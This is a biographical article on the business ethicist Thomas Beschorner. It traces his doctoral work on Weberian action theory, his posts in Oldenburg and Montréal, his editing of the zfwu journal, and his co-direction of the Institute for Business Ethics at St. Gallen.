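# Thomas Beschorner: the career and work of a business ethicist at the University of St. Gallen

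## Doctoral training in Erfurt and a first theory of business ethics, to 2002

Thomas Beschorner, born in 1970, is a German-speaking economist who works on business ethics, the study of moral questions about economic systems and firms. He has been Professor of Business Ethics at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland since 2011 and is a director of its Institute for Business Ethics. Specialists know him for an approach that starts from what people in firms do and believe, which he later named cultural business ethics. They also know him as an editor of the *Zeitschrift für Wirtschafts- und Unternehmensethik* (zfwu), a German-language journal of the field. He also writes often for the press.

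Beschorner completed his doctorate in 2001 at the Max Weber Centre of the University of Erfurt, in eastern Germany. Neither his University of St. Gallen profile nor his EconBiz library record, both titled *Thomas Beschorner*, lists a first degree or a post before the doctorate, but EconBiz lists a publication from 1998.

Magnus Schlette, a philosopher on the Centre's staff, describes it in *Max-Weber-Kolleg für kultur- und sozialwissenschaftliche Studien an der Universität Erfurt* (2006) as a centre for advanced study, a research institute and a graduate school in one. It opened in April 1998, before any other part of the newly founded university. Established scholars from sociology, philosophy, economics, law, history and theology come for one to five years, free of duties at their home universities, and supervise doctoral students alongside their own research. The students report on their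 progress to the whole Centre twice a year, in writing and in person. All seven members of the first intake received their doctorates in 2001, and the date suggests that Beschorner was one of them. His supervisor was Hans Nutzinger, an economist from Kassel who was also at the Centre, working on how to justify and apply a modern business ethics. The Centre influenced the thesis, which draws heavily on the sociologist Max Weber.

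### Four positions on where morality belongs

In *Corporate Social Responsibility, Corporate Citizenship, Corporate Governance*, Beschorner dates the start of German-language business ethics as a systematic discipline to about the early 1980s. By the time he wrote his thesis, four positions had developed.

Karl Homann, a philosopher and economist in Munich, places morality in the rules of the market. A firm that alone pays for cleaner production may lose to rivals that do not, so appeals to individual managers' consciences achieve little, whereas a rule that binds every competitor removes this disadvantage. Homann works with homo oeconomicus, the economist's model of a person who always acts in their own best interests, and looks for rules under which even such people produce good results. Within such rules, he and Franz Blome-Drees wrote in 1992, firms' long-run profit maximisation is "their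 moral duty" and not merely a privilege. Beschorner quotes this passage as typical of the school in *Kulturalistische Wirtschaftsethik* (2013). Homann brings in a separate ethics for firms only at a second stage, where the rules have gaps.

Josef Wieland, in Konstanz, calls his position governance ethics. He starts from the transaction-cost economics of Oliver Williamson, who studied the costs of making and policing agreements between people who have incomplete information and may cheat. Williamson's remedy was control and supervision. Wieland adds that cooperation also depends on moral commitments, which he treats as a distinct kind of incentive that can't be fully converted into money. People in a firm therefore work in several "languages" at once, including legal, technical and moral ones, and the practical task is to design the organisation's rules so that the moral language has some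 effect.

Horst Steinmann, a professor of management at Erlangen-Nuremberg, sees ethics as a corrective to the profit principle. In his view, managers in a market economy may presume that pursuing profit is legitimate unless a particular way of earning it brings the firm into conflict with the people it affects. Managers then owe those people a peaceful settlement reached by argument.

Peter Ulrich, in St. Gallen, grants profit no such presumption. His integrative economic ethics examines the moral assumptions hidden in market reasoning. When a manager explains that competition forced a decision, Ulrich asks whose claims the manager has already set aside, and by what right. He separates ethical and political reason from economic reason and bases his theory on economic citizens who answer to one another. He thinks theorists who accept market conditions as given and only apply ethics within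 them stop reflecting too early.

### The argument of the dissertation

In 2000, Beschorner tried out his own combination of ideas in a chapter titled *Evolutorische Ökonomik, verstehende Soziologie und Wirtschaftsethik* ("evolutionary economics, interpretive sociology and business ethics"), in a volume he helped edit. The Marburg publisher Metropolis published his dissertation, *Ökonomie als Handlungstheorie* ("economics as action theory"), in 2002. An action theory explains why and how people act, and Beschorner uses one as the starting point for explaining firms and markets. In Schlette's summary, he aims for a business ethics that neither overburdens firms by ignoring economic necessity nor requires too little of them by presenting whatever they already do as moral.

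Marc Hübscher's 2003 review, *Ökonomische Handlungstheorie und neue Unternehmensethik?*, covers the book part by part. The book opens with environmental management, a field with many instruments but little theory, and contrasts it with business ethics, where Beschorner finds the reverse. He then turns to Homann and Wieland, because both built their ethics from economics and so offer the best test of what economics lacks.

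Beschorner raises a practical and a methodological objection to Homann. The practical objection, which many other critics shared, concerns the second stage of Homann's scheme. If people in firms follow their own advantage under the rules, they will treat a gap in the rules as an opportunity, and the model does not explain why they would suddenly behave morally there. A defender of Homann can answer that firms often gain in the long run from closing the gap, for instance by agreeing on an industry standard, but this meets the objection only where closing the gap is profitable.

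Beschorner's deeper objection to Homann is methodological. Homann uses homo oeconomicus as a theory of situations. He describes the incentives people face, assumes that everyone reads them alike, and derives their behaviour. He treats what an action means to the person performing it as just one more restriction. Beschorner replies with Weber's interpretive method, in which the observer first reconstructs how the actor sees the situation and then explains what the actor does. He adds that Homann's model captures only the type of social order that arises from matching interests, and explains little about how colleagues in a firm deal with one another. Beschorner is disputing the claim that the model is complete, as he later confirmed. In 2013 he accepted homo oeconomicus as a legitimate method so long as economists present it as one view among several, and he dismissed the familiar complaint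 about its bleak picture of human nature as irrelevant. The sociologist Andrea Maurer also treats the model as a special case of intentional action in *Action Theories and Models of Men within Sociology* (2013), which gives some outside support to the limited role Beschorner assigns it.

His objection to Wieland is narrower. Wieland holds that the ethics of individuals and the ethics of institutions shape each other, yet his theory, as he concedes, gives the individual no systematic place. Beschorner considers this the main task of a business ethics, since people have to apply the rules and recognise a moral problem before any procedure can deal with it. He discusses Ulrich and Steinmann more briefly, between the critical and the constructive parts. He sympathises with Ulrich's firmness about norms but finds nothing connecting it to the social sciences, a complaint he would sharpen once he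 worked in St. Gallen. He finds that connection in Steinmann, but also a contradiction between an unconditional commitment to peace and a standing presumption in favour of profit.

The constructive half of the book is based on Weber's types of action. Traditional action follows habit. Purposive-rational action weighs means against ends, and homo oeconomicus is its pure form. Value-rational action follows a conviction regardless of the result. Each type corresponds to a kind of order: habit becomes custom, the pursuit of interests produces markets, and shared convictions support an order that people obey because they consider it legitimate. Social relationships link individual acts to the order, because people can adjust to one another only if they share typical expectations. None of the types reduces to another, so acting from conviction cannot be explained as a calculation of means and ends.

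Beschorner takes the concept of routines from evolutionary economics, which studies how economic behaviour develops over time and does not assume a complete ability to decide. People rely on routines because they face more uncertainty than they are competent to work through. He sorts routines by how much reflection they involve, from bodily skills through everyday working knowledge to recipes that a person applies step by step. Because so much of business life is routine, he describes it as oriented towards purposes and reserves full purposive rationality for the theorist's pure case. In the last part he applies the idea to the firm, where unwritten customs guide behaviour as informal institutions. In one section heading there, he replaces the usual presumption in favour of profit maximisation with a "presumption of incorrectness". He only sketches his practical proposals, which cover participative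 management, company philosophies, communication with stakeholders, and path dependence, the way earlier choices narrow later ones.

Value-oriented action has what Beschorner calls a double status. It is an empirical category, because some people act from conviction and sociologists can observe them doing so. It is also an ethical standpoint as a regulative idea, Kant's term for an ideal that guides action although nobody fully attains it.

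In an invented example, the buyer at a furniture company can legally switch to cheaper timber from a sawmill with a bad safety record. Homann would look for a rule that binds all furniture makers. Wieland would ask whether the company has a supplier code and whether anybody enforces it. An analyst following Beschorner would begin with the buyer, who for ten years has compared price, delivery time and moisture on the same form. The form does not include safety, so she does not see a moral question at all. A list of costs and benefits would not reveal this, because the problem is how she defines the situation. Now a colleague who has visited the sawmill refuses to countersign the order. He has not calculated anything, since Beschorner describes a moral disposition as something a person calls up rather than chooses. Whether the refusal changes the order depends on the company's customs, above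 all on whether people there consider an objection that has no cost figure. His conviction helps explain what the company does next, but whether he is right can be judged only against the ideal.

### The prize and the review

The dissertation won the Plansecur Foundation's 2002 science prize for business ethics, according to the University of St. Gallen. The foundation works from a Christian standpoint and wants business ethics research that people can also put to use, as it explained in a later call for entries (Plansecur-Stiftung, 2008).

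Hübscher's review appeared in the zfwu, whose editorial staff already included Beschorner, according to the imprint of zfwu (2001). In the issue after the review, zfwu (2003), Beschorner is listed as one of five editors, with his supervisor Nutzinger and his opponent Wieland on the advisory board. Hübscher presented his doctoral project in that issue and later joined the editors, as EconPapers' *Zeitschrift für Wirtschafts- und Unternehmensethik* records. His praise is therefore less reliable, but his criticism probably isn't, since he was a young scholar criticizing an editor in the editor's own journal.

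Hübscher calls the interpretive approach to business ethics a programme with a future. He recommends the book without reservation to anyone who still believes that homo oeconomicus gives economics a theory of action, and he thinks it succeeds in redefining economics by its subject matter instead of its method. He is not convinced that Beschorner also delivers the business ethics promised in the introduction, one with both theoretical substance and practical relevance. He thinks the book lays a foundation from which work on such an ethics can begin. That seems fair, since the ethical proposals come late in the book and remain building blocks.

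Hübscher also objects that Beschorner leaves "ethics" unexplained for most of the book and defines it only near page 180, as an ethics of duty in Kant's tradition. Hübscher thinks it is hard to base a theory full of empirical content on an ethics of pure reason, and he points out that Kant may have had good reasons for keeping experience out of his foundations. He would have liked to see Beschorner try John Dewey's pragmatism or Zygmunt Bauman's postmodern ethics.

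The charge of inconsistency goes too far. A researcher can describe how people act from conviction and still judge their convictions by a standard that does not come from the description, much as a historian of law can hold views on justice. But Hübscher does expose Beschorner's failure to show how the ideal influences the buyer with her form. According to Hübscher, Beschorner himself admitted that the relation between purposive and value-rational action remained unclear. Dewey, for whom moral standards grow out of practice, would have given him material for explaining that influence.

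The objection about Weber is the stronger of the two. Beschorner explains value-rationality through Kant's notion of what is good in itself. Weber, however, spoke of a "polytheism of values", in which modern people hold different and often hostile ultimate values that no science can rank. Value-rational action, for Weber, follows whatever the actor holds to be good. Hübscher allows that the Kantian reading is possible but thinks it keeps Beschorner from taking individual values seriously. This is a real weakness, because a manager who turns down a qualified applicant out of loyalty to his clan, at a loss to the company, acts value-rationally by Weber's definition, and hardly anybody would call the act moral. A theory that treats value-rationality as a moral disposition needs some way to distinguish this manager from the man who would not sign for the timber, and Weber's category does not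 provide one.

Beschorner's later wording also suggests this, since his 2013 article uses only the factual half of the double status of 2002. He still quotes Kant there to explain value-rationality, but adds that he means it empirically. He describes Weber's types as methodological tools and expressly not as normative ideals, allows ideas of legitimacy to vary between societies and periods, and presents the whole approach as descriptive ethics, with at most a bridge to normative ethics.

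## Posts in Oldenburg and Montréal, and work in academic networks, 2002 to 2010

Beschorner divided the years after his doctorate between Oldenburg, in north-western Germany, and Montréal. He had trained as a merchant in wholesale and foreign trade before studying economics at Kassel and at University College Galway in Ireland, according to the author note in Beschorner (2003), *Wirtschaft und Ethik*, an article for Oldenburg's university magazine. After the doctorate he went to Montréal to teach and do research, and in June 2002 he became head of a research group in Oldenburg.

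### GELENA, 2002 to 2007

The abbreviation GELENA comes from the group's German name, Gesellschaftliches Lernen und Nachhaltigkeit ("societal learning and sustainability"). The members were early-career researchers from several disciplines who worked either at the University of Oldenburg or at the Institute for Ecological Economy Research (IÖW) in Berlin. Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research supported the group through its initiative for social-ecological research. IÖW's *Social Learning and Sustainability (GELENA)* lists six people on the Berlin side.

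GELENA studied participatory learning, in which the people concerned with a problem work on it together instead of receiving a solution from experts. A manufacturer might, for example, develop a low-energy appliance with the households that will use it. The researchers looked at such processes in product development, in organisations and in science itself, with climate change as their case. They divided the work into seven connected modules and set out to analyse participatory learning, try it in practice and develop a theory of it. Beschorner had only sketched participative management and communication with stakeholders at the end of his dissertation, so the project gave him a chance to examine both more closely.

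The group also taught introductory courses in theory and seminars in which students practised ethical reflection and learned how a company might set up a system for managing its values. For a "consulting academy" on values and environmental management, it worked with a Protestant academy in the Palatinate and with the Plansecur Foundation, which had just given Beschorner its prize. The students discussed sustainable management with practitioners and academics and then tried ethical consulting themselves. In 2006 the University of Oldenburg gave Beschorner its annual teaching award, according to the University of St. Gallen.

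In the magazine article, Beschorner argues that states have lost some of their control over international firms, while a critical public watches these firms more closely. His example is the Brent Spar, an oil platform that Shell planned to sink until protests threatened its sales. He distinguishes two ways of dealing with stakeholders, the groups that can make claims on a firm. Managers who take the strategic approach pay attention to groups with the power to affect the firm, and at best learn something useful from them. In the normative-critical approach, managers ask whose claims are justified, however weak the group.

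Beschorner suspects that a workable business ethics needs both approaches, but he doesn't explain which should prevail when they conflict. They could conflict in a case like the Brent Spar. Greenpeace had overstated the pollution on the platform, which Beschorner mentions but treats as secondary. A strategist at Shell would give in anyway because of the lost sales. A manager asking whether the protesters were right would have to consider the error first, and might still conclude that nobody should dump a platform at sea.

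Like the dissertation, the article starts from the individual. Beschorner writes that only people can act ethically and that a firm merely coordinates what they do. He concludes that a firm should open up its decisions so that people can argue about responsibility, rather than simply appeal to its employees' good character. His proposals range from workshops on a shared mission statement to a board with members from external stakeholder groups.

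### Habilitation and the Canadian posts

While still leading GELENA, Beschorner was a visiting professor at McGill University in Montréal in 2005 and 2006. In 2007 he completed his habilitation at Oldenburg, the postdoctoral qualification that traditionally qualifies scholars for a professorship in German-speaking countries. Candidates usually submit a second thesis or a comparable set of articles and give a lecture to the faculty, which then grants them the right to teach their subject independently.

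From 2007 to 2009 he was DAAD Professor at the Université de Montréal. The DAAD (German Academic Exchange Service) helps pay for such posts, which bring academics from Germany to foreign universities for a limited term. He then became *professeur associé* at the university's Canadian Centre for German and European Studies (CCEAE). In Québec this title usually means an adjunct, who is attached to a university without a regular post there, rather than an associate professor, who is called a *professeur agrégé*.

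The dates come from Beschorner's CV at the University of St. Gallen, and the title pages of the zfwu are consistent with them. zfwu (2004) lists him in both Montréal and Oldenburg, a year before the McGill post began, and zfwu (2007) lists him as a professor with only the Montréal address. He stayed connected with Montréal for some time after his call to St. Gallen in 2011.

### Justification and application

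Hübscher had complained in 2003 that the dissertation joined an ethics of pure reason to a theory full of empirical content. Beschorner (2006) took up a version of this problem for an international readership in *Ethical Theory and Business Practices*, an article on discourse ethics in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. The German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas developed discourse ethics, which holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free discussion where only the better argument counts.

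Beschorner judges approaches to business ethics by two criteria: whether they can give good reasons for their moral principles (justification), and whether people can act on those principles under the conditions in which they actually work (application). He uses these criteria to compare Ulrich's integrative economic ethics, the Nuremberg school around Steinmann, and the idea of "good conversation" from Frederick Bird, a Canadian business ethicist. In 2003 Beschorner had already led the editing of a zfwu issue that opened with an essay by Bird, based on about thirty case studies of international companies in Africa, South America and Asia.

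He concludes that discourse ethics can justify moral principles, but that applying them takes a good understanding of the institutions that have developed in people's culture and of their lifeworlds, the everyday assumptions they share without noticing. He therefore recommends linking discourse ethics to critical social science.

The furniture company from the earlier example shows how the two criteria differ. The sawmill's workers could hardly accept a rule that buyers should take the cheapest timber whatever the risk to the people cutting it, so discourse ethics gives a clear reason to reject it. But the workers are not present when the buyer fills in her form, and the form has no line for safety, so nobody starts the discussion in which the rule would be rejected. To change that, someone has to know how the purchasing department works, who may raise an objection there and what happens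 to a person who does.

This answers part of Hübscher's complaint, because it gives the moral ideal and the empirical study separate tasks. But Ulrich's side could reply that an ethicist who studies what people in a firm are ready to hear may start to weaken the principle until it suits them, and so accept the conditions that ethics should question. Beschorner could rightly answer that understanding a purchasing department does not mean approving of it. Still, knowledge of an institution is not enough to decide when to adapt a principle to it and when to demand that it change.

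In the 2006 article, Beschorner also uses "cultural business ethics" as a label for the Nuremberg school. By 2013 he had taken over the German equivalent as the name for his own approach. This fits his dissertation, where he had found in Steinmann's work the connection to the social sciences that he thought Ulrich's lacked.

### The Transatlantic Doctoral Academy

In Montréal, Beschorner set up a programme for doctoral students from Canadian and German universities, the Transatlantic Doctoral Academy on Corporate Responsibility (TADA). Jan Borkowski's *Unternehmensverantwortung im kanadischen Winter* (2009) describes its first session, held at the Université de Montréal from 19 to 24 January 2009. Fifteen doctoral students attended, from economics and business, political science, sociology, history, industrial relations, psychology and law. Beschorner organised and led the academy, with support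 from the DAAD and the Plansecur Foundation. The academy held regular meetings and paid for research stays across the Atlantic.

The students spent four days presenting their theses and criticising one another's. One was studying what influences managers' decisions about mass layoffs and plant closures in Québec. Another was studying whether local, international or transnational courts could hold companies responsible for violating the basic rights of indigenous communities in the Andes. The group also spent half a day with people from business. Claude Perras of the mining and aluminium company Rio Tinto Alcan told them that the company was moving from a paternalistic idea of responsibility towards partnership with the people around its sites, such as a bauxite mine in Ghana, and that this gave it an advantage over more ruthless competitors. Perras was a manager describing his own employer.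 His account is a clear example of the strategic approach from Beschorner's 2003 article, since the benefit to the company serves as a reason for behaving well.

A year later the academy had 18 students. *Keep the Balance* (Renner and Wiehmeier, 2010) reports that in February 2010 five groups worked on the case of a German company with a Christian background that had power struggles and no consistent values. The groups recommended a code of conduct, a clear position on the Christian values and a more transparent leadership structure. The students then travelled to Toronto for a joint workshop with the Canadian Business Ethics Research Network. In a talk there, Florian Wettstein, then at the University of St. Thomas in the United States, argued that companies should have direct human rights obligations. The following year, he and Beschorner became co-directors in St. Gallen.

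By the fourth session, in Montréal in October 2010, Beschorner was sharing the role of host with Emmanuel Raufflet of the business school HEC Montréal and Matthias Schmidt of the Beuth Hochschule in Berlin. The workshop there dealt with the vocabulary of the field. As Thomas Hajduk reports in *CSR, Sustainability and Other Confusing Terms* (2011), the Canadian philosopher Chris MacDonald argued that corporate social responsibility (CSR), the duties of firms towards society beyond profit and obedience to the law, was too narrow to replace ethics in business. He found "sustainability" unclear and thought "ethics" was also open to misunderstanding, since people may take it to mean a set of laws or a utopian standard. The participants agreed that "responsibility" was the most important of the three words in CSR. Beschorner's own article on CSR, corporate citizenship and corporate governance discusses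 why companies increasingly use such terms and how to separate them so that they mark a real difference.

The academy continued after the four sessions planned at the start. The Transatlantic Doctoral Academy on Corporate Responsibility's *Call for Applications* (2011) invited a new group for two years, this time from Swiss universities as well. The academy charged no fees and covered travel, food and accommodation. Beschorner, Raufflet and Schmidt remained in charge, and the institute in St. Gallen joined the sponsors. The call repeats the 2006 article's theme of balancing the application of ethics in business with its philosophical justification. The schedule ran from October 2011 to a ninth session in St. Gallen in May 2013. No later public record of the programme seems to exist, so it probably ended with this second group.

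The reports on these sessions all appeared in the zfwu, which Beschorner co-edited. Borkowski himself worked on respectful leadership, one of the thesis topics he describes. The reports are good evidence of who attended and what people discussed, but weaker evidence of the academy's quality. They don't show how many students finished their theses or stayed in the field.

### The Berliner Forum and the zfwu

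The journal grew out of another network of young researchers, the Berliner Forum, which began in 1996 and was for doctoral and habilitation candidates in business ethics. The forum described itself as open to every school of thought and every discipline in a notice for its 24th meeting (Berliner Forum, 2008). Members from the German-speaking countries met for two days twice a year to present and debate their current projects.

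The Forum also organised a larger conference in September 2002 at the Max Weber Centre in Erfurt, where Beschorner had taken his doctorate the year before. The University of Erfurt's *Tagung zur "Wirtschafts- und Unternehmensethik"* (2002) announced 75 participants from universities and business, who were to ask whether the field needed a new direction. Professors were to present the four approaches that had dominated the field until then, the same four that Beschorner discusses in his dissertation.

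The zfwu began publication in 2000, with the Forum as its publishing body, according to the Heidelberg University Library's record of zfwu (2000). The 2003 author note calls Beschorner its founder, but he was probably not the only one, because in 2001 he shared the editorial work with Matthias König and Olaf Schumann, a founding member of the Forum. By 2003 the journal listed Beschorner, König, Schumann, Markus Breuer and Alexander Brink as editors in place of the Forum. Bettina Hollstein, from Erfurt, had joined them by 2004. König had left by 2007, and Hübscher was an editor by 2012. The words "Berliner Forum" stayed on the title page until at least 2013.

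The journal published three issues a year, in German and English. An issue usually opened with a main article by a well-known author, but the editors opened with a younger scholar's article if it was good enough, as they explained in zfwu (2001). They often printed a critical reply directly after an article. By 2012 the advisory board included both Ulrich and Wieland, who represented rival schools.

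In *Building and Cultivating the Entire Field of Business and Economic Ethics* (2020), Georges Enderle calls the zfwu "a reputable voice" in the field, appreciated mostly by German-speaking scholars. Because Enderle had served on the journal's advisory board, his remark about its limited reach is more informative than his praise.

Much of the published discussion of Beschorner's theory appeared in this journal. It published Hübscher's review of the dissertation and Beschorner's 2013 article on cultural business ethics, which was the main article of an issue he edited with Hübscher and Hajduk. The journal required double-blind review for every contribution, so authors and reviewers did not learn each other's names, and zfwu (2013) printed a reply by the philosopher Matthias Kettner after the article. Blind review and a printed reply are real safeguards, but the editors chose who would reply,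 and reviewers in a small field can often guess whose work they are reading. Reactions from outside the journal are therefore better evidence of how far the theory has spread.

Beschorner was still an editor in early 2016, when zfwu (2016) listed his St. Gallen institute as one of its two addresses. Nomos replaced Rainer Hampp as the journal's publisher that year. A University of Bayreuth record of zfwu under Nomos lists him as one of six editors, which suggests that he stayed for a time after the change. He had left by 2026, when the publisher's page for zfwu listed Anika Albert, Brink, Michaela Haase, Hollstein, Hübscher and Christian Neuhäuser as editors. Of these, only Brink was already an editor in 2003.

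## Co-directing the Institute for Business Ethics in St. Gallen since 2011

The Institute for Business Ethics (IWE-HSG), which Beschorner joined from Montréal, began with a request from the churches. In 1977 the parliament of the Catholic community in the canton of St. Gallen received a motion on business ethics. A commission of both Christian denominations then published a report in 1981 on how the university could promote social and business ethics. According to the institute's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2012* (2012), the churches thought that too little of the university's economics teaching dealt with making economic life more humane. Alois Riklin, the university's president, supported the idea. The university and the churches funded a research centre, which opened in 1983 with Georges Enderle, later a member of the institute's board, as its director.

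In 1987 the university appointed Peter Ulrich to the first chair of business ethics in the German-speaking countries. He took over the research centre and in 1989 helped found the institute, which is among the oldest of its kind in the world, according to IWE-HSG's *A Short Historical Summary*. The first was probably a centre that opened at Bentley College in the United States in 1976.

Ulrich led the institute for twenty years and retired in the summer of 2009. His vice-director, Ulrich Thielemann, left in 2010, and Martin Hilb, another St. Gallen professor, ran the institute until the university filled the post. The staff agreed to almost 300 requests for lectures, interviews and articles in 2009 and 2010, according to the University of St. Gallen's *HSG Jahresbericht / Annual Report 2009-2010* (2010). The institute already had a public audience when Beschorner, who would write a great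 deal for the press, took over.

### The appointment

The university advertised internationally for Ulrich's successor, and an appointment committee examined the applications. The Senate, which represents the academic staff, and the Board of Governors, which oversees the university, chose Beschorner and Florian Wettstein. In a notice dated 30 June, the University of St. Gallen (2010) announced that the cantonal government had given its required approval. Both men took office on 1 February 2011.

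Beschorner and Wettstein became directors together. Beschorner came as a professor and Wettstein as a tenure-track associate professor, a post that normally becomes permanent only after a later review. Wettstein has since become a professor as well.

### What a director does

When the two men started, the institute's statutes, the University of St. Gallen's *Satzung des Instituts für Wirtschaftsethik an der Universität St. Gallen* (2005), put the directors in charge of daily management. They hired staff, planned the work programme, drafted the budget and wrote the annual report. A supervising committee had to approve their strategy and budget. It consisted of two to four university teachers and at least two outsiders, and the university chaplains could also join. Hilb, the former interim director, chaired this committee in Beschorner's first years.

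The university replaced these rules with a new *Satzung des Instituts für Wirtschaftsethik an der Universität St. Gallen (2024)*, in force since January 2025. An advisory board with no decision-making power took the committee's place. The directors are now responsible for the strategy and the budget, although the president of the university still approves the annual accounts. They settle important questions by majority vote, and since there are now three of them, two can outvote the third. They also choose a managing director from among themselves, who represents the institute and chairs their meetings.

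Directors also have to raise money, because the institute must fund itself in the long run through research grants, university contributions, courses for managers, paid services and sponsorship.

### Three chairs

Martin Kolmar, an economics professor specialising in applied microeconomics, joined as third director in June 2017 and brought his staff with him. IWE-HSG's *Organizational structure* still lists Beschorner, Kolmar and Wettstein as directors, and its *news reports* through August 2026 mention no change.

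Each of the three leads a team with its own research area. Beschorner's is called "Economy – Culture – Ethics". Its members study business and morality as parts of a culture. They look for moral guidance in what people already do, an approach Beschorner calls "ethics from below", and apply it to corporate responsibility, corruption and the ethics of digital technology.

Wettstein works on business and human rights. Lawyers and philosophers traditionally assigned human rights duties to governments alone, and his team asks how far such duties extend to companies and who should enforce them. Much of its research concerns the Swiss commodities trade. Since 2020, when Wettstein's chair set up a centre for African research, much of it has also concerned Africa. He is also editor-in-chief of the *Business and Human Rights Journal*.

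Kolmar works on normative economics, the study of whether economic outcomes are good. He examines the value judgements in mainstream theory, including the idea that people are better off when they get what they prefer. He wants to replace homo oeconomicus with a model that draws on evolutionary biology, neuroscience and psychology.

In the case of the timber buyer, Wettstein's team would ask what the furniture company owes the sawmill's workers as rights holders. Kolmar's team might doubt that a cheaper table makes the customers better off. Beschorner's team would still start with the form, which has no line for safety.

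Beschorner and Kolmar both criticise homo oeconomicus, but Kolmar goes further. In IWE-HSG's *Jahresbericht 2022* (2022), his team calls mainstream theory untenable as a source of value judgements and looks to the natural sciences for a replacement. Beschorner accepted the model in 2013 as one method among several, and he takes his alternative from sociology. The institute, which once had a single doctrine in Ulrich's approach, therefore now has at least two different approaches to correcting economics.

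### Building on Ulrich

The new directors described their relation to Ulrich in the annual report for 2012 and repeated the passage almost word for word for years. They wrote that the "new IWE" followed the spirit of his integrative economic ethics. They kept his division of the subject into the ethics of the economic order, of companies and of citizens. They also said they would develop the St. Gallen approach by linking the justification of moral standpoints more closely to their application.

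The second half of this programme comes from Beschorner's 2006 article on discourse ethics. The directors were blunter in the research profile in their 2012 report. They rejected a business ethics that accepts market pressure as a fact of nature, and Ulrich would have agreed. They also rejected one that only works out a justified moral standpoint. Though they were polite about Ulrich, their predecessor, they were correcting him on this second point, which Beschorner had long seen as a fault in his theory.

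Ulrich took part in the discussion and edited a volume on St. Gallen business ethics with Beschorner and Wettstein. The volume came out of an anniversary conference and brought former and current members into dialogue. IWE-HSG's *Jahresbericht 2015* (2015) describes the debates at the conference as controversial.

The link to Ulrich later loosened. In IWE-HSG's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2025), the directors base their connection to the integrative idea on the range of disciplines and cultures their three chairs cover. For Ulrich, however, "integrative" meant bringing ethical reason into economic reason, and an institute could cover many disciplines without doing that.

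The statutes changed in the same direction. The 2005 statutes defined the institute's research by Ulrich's three levels of citizens, companies and the market order. The 2024 statutes refer instead to the justification and application of ethical values "in different cultural contexts", which is close to Beschorner's own vocabulary. The directors can propose changes to the statutes, so they probably contributed to the wording. But the legal basis for the revision was a new university law from 2023, which may explain its timing.

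### Projects and partners

Beschorner's largest early project began in April 2011, two months after he arrived. He worked with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and researchers from several European universities to study how governments can encourage companies to act responsibly in particular industries. The group covered eight countries and five industries: construction, chemicals, financial services, retail and telecommunications. In April 2014 it presented its findings in Brussels and discussed them with more than 80 experts from business, politics and civil society.

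A smaller project used start-up money from the university's research fund. Beschorner and his doctoral student David Risi wanted to know whether corporate social responsibility managers really change anything. They studied the job itself and how these managers deal with top management in companies in Switzerland, Germany and Austria. From 2013 to 2016, the same fund paid for a project on how agricultural companies learn to deal with non-economic demands.

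Other work was closer to consulting. For the German company compamedia, the institute developed a method for measuring and comparing what medium-sized firms do for society. Participating firms could see how they compared with competitors, and exemplary ones received a seal. The seal appeals to a firm's interest in its reputation, so the project serves only the strategic half of the business ethics that Beschorner had outlined in 2003.

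In their 2012 report, the directors described their course as a balancing act in which they were glad to work with progressive companies but would criticise companies where necessary. That year the Novartis foundation supported a human rights project of Wettstein's, while his team assessed candidates for the Public Eye Awards, with which Greenpeace and the Swiss group Erklärung von Bern shamed companies for social and environmental harm. Working with both a corporate foundation and critics of business is some evidence of independence. However, the project lists include the funders but not the amounts, so they don't show how much the institute depended on business.

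Beschorner's later grants came mainly from public research funding. From December 2018 to March 2020 the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNF) supported a project on the digital society that he led with Miriam Meckel, a St. Gallen professor of communication. IWE-HSG's *Jahresbericht 2019* (2019) lists its three cases: systems that score people's social behaviour, contracts that run on blockchains, and sex robots. The university funded the start of a related project on robot ethics, which examined what robots should be allowed to do for people and whether people could have responsibilities towards robots.

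In May 2025 the IWE-HSG (2025) announced four years of SNF funding for research on companies that publicly oppose anti-democratic populism in Europe. Christian Voegtlin of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences leads the group, which includes Beschorner and Michelle Meggle from St. Gallen and researchers from Lüneburg and Bath.

### Staff and teaching

The institute grew, partly because Kolmar joined. The team page for 2015 lists 15 people, including the two directors. IWE-HSG's *Jahresbericht 2017* (2017) reports more than 20 after Kolmar's staff had joined. The institute had 18 permanent and 8 associated members by 2022, and 20 and 9 by 2025. The permanent staff has therefore changed little in size since 2017.

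In 2012 Beschorner and Wettstein were supervising 14 doctoral and 4 habilitation projects, as main or second supervisors. Beschorner was also still running TADA, his transatlantic programme for doctoral students. At least one of its participants, Florian Krause, stayed in the field. Krause, who was writing a thesis in Hanover on Philippa Foot's moral philosophy, had joined the institute by 2017. In 2025 he taught courses there from the first year to master's level.

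In 2012 Beschorner taught or co-taught seven courses, ranging from an introduction to business ethics for bachelor's students to a doctoral course with Wettstein. In one, students worked on launching what the institute called the first Swiss platform for voluntary work. He also directed a new certificate course in CSR for managers, in German and English. For 2025 the institute lists only two courses under his name, one on the ethics of financial services, which he had also taught in 2012, and one in an executive MBA that St. Gallen runs with ETH Zurich.

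Beschorner also influenced teaching through the *Kontextstudium*, the general-studies programme in which students take humanities and social science subjects alongside their main degree. The university reformed the programme and created eight areas of specialisation, including history, media, technologies and responsibility. Beschorner coordinated the responsibility area with Rolf Wüstenhagen, a colleague who worked on renewable energy. It opened in autumn 2018 with 18 courses, four more than the law area that Wettstein helped to coordinate. The reform also introduced seminars in which teachers from different disciplines work together, to connect general studies more closely with the main subjects. This suited the institute, since a future banker who never chooses an ethics course may still encounter ethics in a seminar on banking.

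Since 2016 Beschorner has also taught at UniDistance Suisse, a Swiss distance-learning university. According to UniDistance Suisse's *Prof. Dr Thomas Beschorner*, he teaches business ethics in the German-language bachelor's degree in economics, in a module also open to history students.

### The 2022 HSG Impact Award

The university, formerly called Hochschule St. Gallen (HSG), gives its HSG Impact Awards to research projects with a clearly recognisable effect on society. In 2022 Beschorner and Kolmar shared one of three awards for "Ethics of the Covid-19 Pandemic", a series of articles in leading German-language media in which they argued that the pandemic raised social and ethical questions as well as medical and economic ones. A jury of practitioners and members of the university chose the winners, and the ceremony was on 21 May.

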